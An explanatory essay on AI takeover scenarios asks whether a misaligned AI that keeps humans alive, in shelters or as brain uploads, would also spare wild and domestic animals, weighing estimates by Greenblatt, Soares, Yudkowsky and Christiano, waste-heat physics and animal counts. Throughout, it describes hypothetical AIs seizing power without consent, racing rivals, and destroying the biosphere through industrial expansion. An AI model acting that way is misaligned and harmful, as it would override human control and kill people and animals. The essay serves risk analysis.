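# Whether an AI that spares humans would also spare wild and domestic animals

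## AI takeover, and what it would mean to spare people or animals

Researchers who study AI risk often ask whether people would survive if AI systems seized control of the world. Some think many would, because keeping people alive would take almost none of the systems' resources. Whether wild animals, farm animals and pets would survive too is a separate question, since people can live in places where little else does.

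In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes an AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive. Such an AI might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in an enclosed shelter with an artificial supply of air, water and food. The heat would presumably come from industry, since the waste heat from enough factories and computers could warm the planet that far. The people in the shelter would survive, but whales, fish, birds, cattle and soil mites would die, except for any that were brought inside.

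### Why an indifferent AI would kill people and animals

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ seriously from those its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, rather than programming its aims directly, so it may end up with aims they did not intend, even if it behaves well in every test. In a takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth without people's agreement. Greenblatt does not count power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deal.

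These writers worry most about rapid industrial expansion after a takeover, with AIs running mining, energy production and manufacturing on Earth and then in space. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, so AIs with very different aims could all have reason to expand. Some might not want to, but Greenblatt points out that if several AIs hold power and one of them wants to expand quickly, expansion will happen unless the others stop it or they reach an agreement.

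Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI wholly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all such life that began on Earth. Sentient beings are those able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Plants and animals hold energy that the AI could burn. Even if it ignored them, it could kill them by enclosing the sun in solar collectors, because the Earth would then freeze. An indifferent AI would take energy from both the sun and the forests, provided the fuel in the forests was worth more than the effort of collecting it.

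Soares recalls, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight on the same spot. If so, an AI that burned the whole biosphere would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of giving AIs the aims their developers intend), made a similar objection in a comment on Soares's essay. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error and thought it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industry would wreck the climate. On his account, an AI could kill people and animals by ruining their shared habitat while pursuing other aims, without harvesting anything. Soares has since described the danger in much the same way, telling the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect."

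One of Soares's reasons applies only to people. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might seriously rival the first. An AI would therefore have reason to get rid of people even if it had no use for their bodies, but animals pose no such threat. Animals would also be at less risk during the takeover itself, when an AI might start a pandemic or a war to win power, because its targets would be human. In these respects animals are safer than people, and an AI that killed all humans and then built little could leave much wildlife alive. But industrial expansion would endanger animals as much as people, and a measure that protects people from it, such as a shelter, might not protect animals.

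### How likely people are to survive

Soares's argument concerns an AI that does not care at all, and much of the dispute is over how likely that is. He explains what caring would change with the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the automobile arrived and which are still here because some people like having them around. Greenblatt thinks an AI may well care a little about people, or that other powerful beings may reward it for keeping people alive. He also thinks a little caring is usually enough, because sparing people would take such a small fraction of cosmic resources, all the matter and energy that an AI civilization could eventually reach.

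Greenblatt guesses that, if AI takes over, human extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of people die in expectation, averaged over all possible outcomes. He puts roughly 85% on the AI having at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20% on such a motive failing to protect them, for instance because competition between rival AIs keeps any of them from slowing down. That leaves a chance of nearly 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care a great deal about keeping people alive, and for AIs in no hurry to expand, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Killing during the takeover adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and AIs that actively want people dead, or changed beyond recognition, add about 4. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects around 35% of people to die, which accounts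 for the other half of the expected deaths.

These figures use a broad definition of survival. Greenblatt does not count it as death if an AI turns a person into an upload, a working digital copy of their brain that runs on a computer, provided the person consents or would consent on reflection. His 75% therefore includes worlds where no human bodies remain and worlds where people live in shelters beside an empty seabed, so it is not an estimate of the chance that animals survive.

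A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but gave much lower probabilities, putting the chance that the AI would care "even a little bit" at 10 to 15% at most. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from the AI having acquired real concern for people during training. The reader argued that developers would have to get a great deal right to produce such concern, and that developers who did would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a fair challenge to Greenblatt's 85%, but it assumes that an AI either cares about people fully or not at all. Greenblatt doubts this, since he allows for AIs that care slightly and take over anyway.

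Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dispute the 85% on different grounds. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that an AI might end up with some humanlike preferences but doubt that this would help. They argue that the AI's other preferences would distort its slight concern for people, so it might preserve a version of humanity altered to suit those preferences, and that few of the many ways to care a tiny bit about people are ways that people would want. They consider even a future in which the AI keeps some happy humans in a terrarium a narrow and unlikely outcome. Soares was less categorical in a reply to Christiano, who thought billions of deaths more like 50% likely than 99%. Soares wrote that he was not arguing with high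 confidence against some small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo.

These percentages are all judgments, since nobody has observed a takeover and there is no body of data to base them on. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort," and he has changed his estimates before. In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance to an AI killing more than 99% of people, then revised it to something like 20%. The figures are useful only as a record of how widely informed people disagree.

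Greenblatt and Soares do agree that if AIs hold all the power, and neither care about people nor gain anything by keeping them, everyone dies. The same reasoning applies to animals. It is more pressing for them because most of the reasons these writers give for an AI to hold back are reasons to protect people.

### What there is to spare

To spare beings is to keep them alive when one would lose little or gain something by destroying them. For people the meaning is fairly clear, since those who hope an AI will spare humanity usually mean the individuals now living. It is less clear for animals. An AI could keep individual animals alive, preserve a species by keeping some of its members, or maintain a working ecosystem, which is a community of living things together with the soil, water and climate they depend on. It could also store only genomes and other records, in which case no animals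 would be alive, though the AI might be able to make new ones later.

Zoos show that keeping a species can mean keeping very few of its animals. *Taking stock* (2026), a study of British and Irish zoo and aquarium collections, lists 106,240 vertebrates of 2,629 species, an average of about 40 animals per species. For some species, the collections hold a single animal. One of the bird species is extinct in the wild, so it survives only in captivity and is gone from every ecosystem it once lived in.

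Suppose an AI treated the house sparrow in this way. It is the most abundant wild bird, and *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) estimates its population at about 1.6 billion. Two hundred sparrows in a large aviary, bred carefully, might sustain the species indefinitely. If so, the AI would have saved the species while sparing only about one sparrow in eight million.

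Saving an ecosystem does not save the individual animals in it, because many wild animals have far more offspring than can survive. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, notes in *How many wild animals are there* that a female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs. In a stable population, all but two of those young, on average, die before they reproduce. An AI that fenced off a forest and left it alone would spare the ecosystem, but most of the animals born there would still die young. If it tried instead to protect each animal, it would have to restrain the predators and feed the prey, which would soon turn the forest into a different ecosystem.

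Which of these outcomes counts as success depends on what a person values. Tomasik holds that for anyone who cares about sentience, the number of animals matters more than the number of species. A conservationist might well choose the fenced forest over any number of well-fed animals in enclosures.

### How many people and animals there are

Animals far outnumber people, but some of the counts are much better than others. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects the human population from censuses and from data on births, deaths and migration. *Sustainable Pet Diets* (2026) gives estimates of dog and cat numbers for 2024. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) calculated the number of fish from the tonnage that farms produce and the typical weight of a fish at slaughter. Callaghan and colleagues combined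 expert counts of 724 bird species with amateur birdwatchers' records to estimate the numbers of about 92% of all bird species. The figures for wild mammals come from a team led by Ron Milo at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, whose work Scientific American reported.

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) pooled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and a hard outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders and mites. No comparable scholarly count seems to exist for wild fish, reptiles and amphibians. The figures below are what Tomasik calls his "own amateur estimates." He got those for reptiles and amphibians largely by multiplying densities from a few tropical forests by the total area of tropical forest.

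| Group | Estimate | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 billion | Small | Census Bureau |
| Companion dogs and cats | 528 million dogs, 476 million cats | Strays and other pets are extra | *Sustainable Pet Diets* |
| Farmed land animals, alive at one time | 24 billion | 2007 data, probably higher now | Tomasik |
| Farmed fish, killed in one year | 124 billion in 2019 | 78 to 171 billion | Mood and colleagues |
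| Wild birds | 50 billion | Possibly several hundred billion | Callaghan and colleagues |
| Wild mammals | 56 billion bats, 25 billion rodents | Other mammals are extra | Scientific American |
| Wild reptiles and wild amphibians | 100 billion to 100 trillion of each | Rough guess | Tomasik |
| Wild fish | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion or more | Rough guess | Tomasik |
| Land arthropods | 10 billion billion | 5 to 20 billion billion | Rosenberg and colleagues |

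The two farm figures measure different things. The 24 billion figure is an old estimate of how many animals are alive on farms at any one time, which is what an AI would find if it took over tomorrow. The fish figure is the number killed each year, not the number alive on a given day, and it excludes fish that die during rearing. About 80 billion farmed land animals are killed each year, many more than are alive at once, because many meat chickens live only five to seven weeks.

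Callaghan and colleagues simulated a range of possible totals for birds. The median is about 50 billion, or six birds for every person, but the mean is 428 billion because some of the simulated totals are huge. An older estimate by other ecologists was 200 to 400 billion. Tomasik's range for wild fish is even wider, but catch figures provide a check on its low end. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) calculates that fishing fleets caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish a year on average from 2000 to 2019, so the number alive must be well into the trillions.

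Arthropods far outnumber every other group in the table, at more than a billion for each person. Over 95% of those in the soil are mites or springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their data overrepresent rich countries and seasons when the animals are plentiful, but arthropods would still far outnumber the other groups after any plausible correction. Nobody knows whether mites are sentient. If mites matter morally, the effect of a takeover on animals depends mostly on what happens to the soil; if only vertebrates do, it probably depends on what happens to fish, and so to the oceans, which the AI in Greenblatt's example boils away.

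## What it would cost to keep people alive, and what each option leaves of nature

An AI that cared only slightly about people would have reason to keep them alive in whatever way required it to give up the least. Greenblatt ranks three options by this measure. The AI would give up the most by leaving the Earth intact, less by keeping people in shelters, and the least by keeping them only as uploads. Wild animals would fare worse under the options that require less of the AI. An intact Earth would support them along with people, a shelter would hold only the animals that someone brought inside, and a computer running uploads would need no living things around it.

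Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic environmental damage from industry, would probably take less than a billionth of cosmic resources. Uploading people might take closer to a trillionth, or even less. He gives no separate estimate for shelters, but he expects that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

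Christiano made similar guesses in his comment on Soares's essay. He thought that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth livable enough for people would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Keeping it livable for people is a lower standard than Greenblatt's, since people could survive on a planet that had lost its forests and reefs. Christiano equated a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year, which makes a billionth about $100,000 a year for the whole world.

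### Why waiting is the main expense

Greenblatt and Christiano both treat delay as the largest loss to an AI from sparing people. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are passing out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year about three of them become unreachable, and the reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion. An AI that meant to settle all of it would permanently lose that much for every year it waited. The land and sunlight of one planet are trivial by comparison, because the reachable galaxies contain at least a billion trillion stars.

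At Ord's rate, an AI would lose one part in 5 billion of cosmic resources by delaying a year, and one part in 60 billion by delaying a month. An AI willing to give up a billionth of those resources could therefore wait about five years, while one willing to give up only a trillionth could wait less than two days. If Greenblatt is right that the delay would be under a year, his ceiling of a billionth is more than the delay would require.

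Ord sees little reason for a civilization to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by even one part in 5 billion. A cautious AI might therefore wait for its own reasons, though nothing would oblige it to treat the Earth gently in the meantime.

### The range in which people survive and the biosphere does not

Suppose an AI will use one part in 100 billion of cosmic resources to keep people alive. Keeping them as uploads would take a trillionth of cosmic resources, or a tenth of that budget. Keeping Earth intact would take a billionth at the upper figure, or a hundred times the budget. The AI would therefore save people as uploads, and its industry would destroy the biosphere. The same holds for any budget in the thousandfold range between a trillionth and a billionth.

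The range is narrower if preserving the Earth takes less than a billionth of the AI's resources, as Greenblatt thinks it probably does. If preserving it delayed the AI by a month, the AI would give up one part in 60 billion, and the range would shrink from a thousandfold to about seventeenfold. The AI in the example could accept a delay of 18 days, which is only a little short of a month and would be enough to preserve the whole planet if that took two weeks. Christiano remarked that on the views of Soares's institute, which he found implausible, AI would advance so fast that the delay would be hours or days. In that case preserving the Earth could take about as few resources as keeping people as uploads, and the range would almost vanish. But his estimates concern a planet livable for people, and keeping its wildlife could take more.

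If an AI only wants people to be alive, it will upload them even if it has enough resources to preserve the Earth, and use the remaining resources for something else. A stronger motive to save people makes it possible for the AI to save nature as well, but gives it no reason to. That reason would have to come from concern for nature itself, or from respect for people who want bodies and a living planet.

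### Sunlight, and why a small cost is not a reason to pay

Many people find it hard to believe that an AI with the whole solar system at its disposal would bother with the Earth. The Sun sends its light out in all directions, so at the Earth's distance, about 150 million km, the light is spread over a sphere of that radius. The Earth blocks a disk with a radius of about 6,370 km. Its share of the light is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

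share = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its power if it left a gap for the Earth. This figure follows from the Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) derives the same one.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky grants that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but denies that this would lead an AI to spare it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss it, but he won't give it to a stranger for that reason alone. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, an AI would not give up even a tiny share of its energy for a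 purpose that did not interest it.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI to want all the sunlight. He thinks this is likely because companies profit from AIs that solve hard problems, and training an AI to solve them also trains it to be tenacious. If one company built an AI that was content with a few gigawatts, he expects that the company or a rival would later build one that wanted more.

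Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth, which is far more than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. A third thought Arnault probably would spend $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. But other replies to Yudkowsky held that an AI would have countless causes to support and no evident reason to pick humanity. One reader answered that humans are special at least in having created AI.

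These objections do not refute Yudkowsky's narrow point, which is that an AI would not necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, and that everything depends on what he wants. The point is harder to answer for animals. Beetles and whales did not create AI, so it would have no reason to be grateful to them or curious about them as its makers. The argument for letting harmless beings keep what they already have does cover them, if an AI would respond to it at all.

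Even an AI that wanted people to live could take nearly all of the Earth's sunlight. As Yudkowsky notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If producing food wasted 99% of the energy put into it, people would still need only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight. An AI could supply that much from a power plant and leave the planet dark. The forests, grasslands and ocean plankton would then die, followed by almost everything that feeds on them.

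### How waste heat would affect people and wildlife

An AI's industry on Earth could overheat the planet long before the AI enclosed the Sun. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. If that energy would not otherwise have been released, as with nuclear fusion, the heat adds to what the Sun already provides.

Nachtrieb and Smith put present human energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 3.8 million exajoules a year. Industry that released 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would use about 60 times as much energy as people do now.

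A planet warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a small rise in temperature sheds a good deal of extra heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to derive a simple formula:

warming = T₀ × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C), and q is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. When q is 1%, the warming is about 0.7°C. The table applies the formula to higher temperatures that matter for living things. Balbi and Lingam took the thresholds at 6, 12 and 42°C from earlier studies, and Nachtrieb and Smith use the boiling point of water as the limit to growth on Earth.

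| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present human energy use | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 60 | Added strain on wildlife |
| 6°C | 9% | 520 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12°C | 18% | 1,100 | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 42°C | 72% | 4,400 | The planet begins to lose its water |
| 85°C | 181% | 11,000 | The average surface temperature reaches boiling point |

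Balbi and Lingam think the formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out further changes in the climate, such as warmer air holding more water vapor, which traps more heat. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap only slightly more heat than the 1% case would add, and they have already warmed the planet by more than 1°C. The error probably grows with the temperature, so the worst effects in the table could begin at much lower levels of waste heat. But the formula gives the planet's eventual temperature, and the oceans take decades or longer to warm through, so a short burst of industry would do less damage than the table suggests.

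Somewhere above 6°C of warming, the Earth could lose most of its wildlife and still be habitable for people. For animals, this order matters more than the exact figures. The 6°C threshold comes from simulations of how species depend on one another, in which the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that could have survived the heat. People can retreat into cooled buildings and grow food indoors, and they could keep some livestock and pets the same way, but wild animals cannot do this. An AI that kept the planet just livable enough for people would not need to limit warming enough to prevent the loss of most wildlife.

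Industry could also pass through the dangerous range quickly. If it keeps doubling in size, its energy use would reach the 1% level after about six doublings from today. Three more doublings would bring 6°C of eventual warming, and one more after that would bring 12°C.

Running the same industry on sunlight could reduce the warming, but the panels would take land or sea directly from wildlife. Solar panels add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would cause at most 30% as much warming as fusion for the same amount of power. To match the 1% case, perfect panels would have to cover about 3.6 million square kilometers, an area larger than India. Panels that converted a fifth of the light would need five times as much space, about the area of South America, and could warm the planet more than fusion would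 because they would darken so much more of the surface.

The AI would also have enough fuel to boil the oceans. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that seawater's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen suitable for fusion, could release about 16 trillion exajoules. Boiling away all the world's seawater would take roughly 4 billion exajoules, about 4,000 times less.

A made-up case shows how much time the AI would gain from all this heat. Suppose its factories could double in number every week on Earth but only every two weeks in space, where materials are harder to gather. Going from the 1% level to the boiling point takes about seven and a half doublings. If the AI stopped at 1% and did the rest of its growing in space, those doublings would take fifteen weeks instead of seven and a half. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose one part in 35 billion because of the delay, far below Greenblatt's ceiling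 of a billionth.

The AI that will give up only one part in 100 billion could not do even that. If it wanted people to stay on the Earth's surface and devoted that whole amount to limiting the heat, it could wait 18 days. It would then let waste heat rise to about 30% of absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the planet by 19°C according to the formula and by more in practice. At best, people would live in cooled buildings on a planet where most wild animals had died. An AI can provide only part of the protection, and the first part may not help wildlife, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of the Earth as either saved or destroyed.

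### AIs that are impatient, in a race or inattentive

These estimates all assume an AI that values the distant future about as much as the present, has no rivals to fear and acts on its small preferences. Greenblatt describes how each assumption could fail, and any of these failures would put people at risk as well as animals.

An impatient AI loses more by waiting than Ord's rate implies, because it values later gains less. For example, an AI that loses a millionth of everything it values with each month of delay, and will give up a ten-millionth to keep people alive, can wait three days. If preserving the Earth would delay its industry by a month and uploading everyone would delay it by two days, it will upload people but not preserve the Earth. An AI ten times as impatient could wait only about seven hours, so it would do neither. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover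 less likely in the first place, because much of what the AI wanted would have lost its value by the time it won, and because an impatient AI would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

Competition makes an AI give up much more to keep people alive. When several AIs are racing to expand, one that slows down loses ground to the rest, even though they would lose almost nothing if they all slowed down together. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If the rivals' factories double every week, an AI that pauses for 18 days ends up with about a sixth of the industry of a rival that kept going. If it pauses for two days, it ends up with about a fifth less than the rival. Few AIs that care only slightly about people would accept the larger loss, and many would refuse the smaller one.

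Racing is also worse for nature than for people because one AI acting alone can build a shelter, cool it and defend it, but it cannot keep the oceans cool while its rivals heat them. A livable climate requires all the AIs to show restraint, or some of them to force it on the others. They might well agree to this, since each would give up so little. Soares told Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, nature faces less danger from racing, and its fate depends on what the winner wants. Open war between AIs could put people at greater risk than nature, since the AIs might attack people or seize what people live on while leaving remote forests and seas alone.

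The last exception is an AI that slightly wants to keep people alive but never acts on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to what they are already doing. He thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI, partly because an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better able to handle small tasks along the way.

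Saving nature may take less of an AI's attention than saving people, although nature consists of millions of species with different needs and humans are a single species whose members can ask for help. To upload everyone, an AI would have to scan some eight billion brains, and to shelter everyone it would have to build and run habitats for as long as people lived. It could spare the Earth by following one rule, to keep heavy industry off the planet, and that rule would protect even species it had never considered. An AI with plenty of resources but little attention to give might therefore find leaving the Earth alone the easiest option, even though it requires giving up the most resources.

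## People kept as uploads

An AI that kept people only as uploads could use up the rest of the planet without harming them, as long as their computers had electricity and a way to shed heat. Animals would then survive only if the AI had scanned them too.

### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for emulating an animal's brain. Researchers first record neurons in the living brain to learn how the cells respond. After the animal dies, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and people correct the software's mistakes. This produces a connectome, or wiring map. Programmers then write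 equations for how the neurons fire, use the recordings to set the numbers in those equations, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body.

Until someone runs the model, the scan is only a data file. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression. An AI could store such files indefinitely, perhaps to sell to aliens, but the people stored in them would not think or feel anything. They would survive only as records, much like an extinct species whose DNA is kept in a freezer.

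A running program might not be an upload either. Zanichelli and colleagues call a program a simulation if it only reproduces what a brain does, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal processes that make the brain do it. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

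### How far emulation of animals has got

Researchers have come closest with very small animals, especially the fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, which together contain 166,691 neurons. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, which is about the size of a grain of sand. Correcting the software's tracing took an estimated 44 person-years.

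A wiring map omits a great deal, including the exact strength of each synapse, but it can still predict some behavior. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of about 127,000 neurons, built from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. The researchers gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and tested the model's predictions on living flies. The model predicted that activating any of 11 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It predicted no such effect for 95 other types, and only four had one. The model leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how neurons respond when, for example, an animal is hungry.

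In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, which walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists the shortcuts. The engineers chose by hand how strongly certain brain signals would steer the body, and separate software trained to imitate real flies handled the walking. The simulation largely leaves out learning and hormonal changes.

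After the male fly's map became widely available in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In some of them, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring map produced most of the behavior. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, had made the same point by experiment. They connected a roundworm's wiring to a fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between the two, and the fly walked very realistically. A virtual animal may therefore move convincingly even if nothing like that animal's brain is controlling it.

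The large simulations of mammal brains are not copies of any individual. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores. The program generates the individual connections by rule, because the simulation is based on MRI scans, which cannot show single synapses.

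These limits may not last long after a takeover, since the AIs would presumably be much better than people at neuroscience. The method would also work on any animal with a brain. But nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs, and an AI would find its mistakes more easily in people, because an uploaded person could complain that a memory was missing or that food had no taste. A dog's owner might notice that the dog was behaving oddly, but probably nobody could tell whether a carp had been copied accurately.

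### Scanning people, pets or every animal

If an AI scanned only people, no animals would be left once its industry had destroyed their habitats. Uploads would not need bees to pollinate their food or plankton to make their oxygen, so they would have no practical reason to ask the AI to keep them. They might still miss animals, and the AI might take that into account, most obviously by scanning their pets.

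Keeping pets as uploads along with people would add roughly 0.3% to the resources needed, if those resources rise in proportion to the total number of neurons. At 86 billion neurons each, 8.2 billion people have about 7 × 10²⁰. *Sustainable Pet Diets* puts the number of companion dogs and cats at about a billion, and the 0.3% assumes that each has 2 billion neurons. That figure is probably too high for cats, since *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) found that dogs have the most cortical neurons of the carnivorans it compared. The average pet would need 7 billion neurons for the addition to reach 1%.

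The table extends the calculation to other animals. The numbers of farmed animals and fish are Tomasik's estimates, those of bats and rodents come from Milo's team, and those of arthropods from Rosenberg and colleagues. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures imply about 100 million neurons for a mouse.

| Group | Number of animals | Neurons each | Total compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion dogs and cats | 1 billion | 2 billion (assumed) | 0.3% |
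| Farmed land animals | 24 billion | 2 billion at most (assumed) | Up to 7% |
| Wild bats and rodents | 81 billion | 100 million, as in a mouse | 1% |
| Wild fish | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion | 10 million, roughly as in a zebrafish | 14% to 14 times |
| Soil mites and springtails | 9.5 billion billion | 300, as in a roundworm (probably too low) | 4 times |
| Other soil arthropods | 0.5 billion billion | 100,000, a little below a fruit fly | 70 times |

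Soil arthropods dominate the total. If each of the 10 billion billion soil arthropods had 100,000 neurons, their neurons would outnumber human neurons about 1,400 to one. But about 95% are mites and springtails, most of them far smaller than a fly, and nobody seems to have counted their neurons across many species. The population figures are plausible, since *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* estimates that there are 2 billion billion springtails alone.

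Neuron count may also be the wrong measure of the resources that uploading would take. If imaging the tissue took most of them, insects would account for much less of the total, because their neurons are tiny. The fly tissue that Berg and colleagues imaged filled 0.082 cubic millimeters, while a human brain fills about 1.3 million. Half a billion billion nervous systems of the fly's size would take up only three or four times as much space as all human brains.

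Judging by neuron counts, an AI that could upload humanity using a trillionth of cosmic resources would need about 70 trillionths to upload the larger arthropods. That is about four times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month, and a month's delay might be enough to leave the Earth intact. The AI would also have to search the world's soil for creatures that may live only weeks. Leaving the planet alone might therefore be a better way to save every insect, though uploading every dog would take very few resources.

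Even a complete scan of the animals' brains would not save an ecosystem, because trees, fungi and bacteria have no neurons. The AI would have to model them separately, along with the weather and the soil. If it then let the emulated animals breed and eat one another, most of their young would die, as they do in the wild.

### Scenery and animals that may feel

Uploaded people would need somewhere to live, and an AI could give them a simulated landscape with birds and deer. A bird there could be an emulation, with a working copy of a bird's brain, or just scenery, a moving image with a recorded song and a few rules for when to fly off. Brunton and colleagues' walking fly suggests that visitors would struggle to tell the difference by watching.

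Animals that were only scenery would be much easier to provide. The computer would have to draw a bird only when someone was looking, and it could leave out soil mites altogether. Many people might be content with this, since most of what they get from wildlife is the sight and sound of it. Some might even prefer it on moral grounds, because no animal would be hurt when a hawk caught a rabbit. Pet owners would be harder to satisfy, because they would want their own dog and would know its habits. People who value wild animals for the animals' own sake would not think the scenery had saved any. The size of each group is a guess, and an AI that cared only about keeping people content could give each group only what that group insisted on.

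The choice matters morally only if emulated animals can feel. Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. On their view, a faithful emulation of a dog would feel what the dog felt. Others think experience requires living tissue, or a physical structure that ordinary computers lack. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation.

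Present-day models do not settle the dispute. Mineault writes that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but the models he discusses omit so much that even a functionalist could agree. Trym Braathen, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that Eon Systems' fly should in theory feel pleasure and pain because he believed the company had fully copied a fly's brain. The company's list of shortcuts shows that the copy was incomplete.

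Whether a computer can support experience matters for people as well as animals. If it cannot, uploading everyone would leave no one who feels anything, and Greenblatt's estimate of how many people survive would be too high. If it can, a faithfully emulated dog feels too, since few people doubt that living dogs do. So someone who thinks uploading would save people has no obvious reason to deny that it could save dogs. The case for flies and mites is less certain, because the original animals may not have felt anything.

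### What consent could mean for an animal

Greenblatt's rule requires that people agree to uploading, or that they would agree on reflection. This lets each person judge whether uploading is death, so Greenblatt doesn't have to decide in general whether a copy is the same person. Someone who regards the copy as a stranger can refuse. A person might also object on reflection because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterward.

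A dog cannot agree to be uploaded, and there may be no fact about what it would think on reflection, because a dog that could reflect on brain scanning would be a very different animal. Human infants cannot agree either, but we can ask what they would say as adults. A strict reading of the rule would count every animal upload as a death. That seems too harsh, because a dog that wakes in a simulated kitchen, smells its owner and wants its breakfast has everything it wanted the day before and no opinion about its old body.

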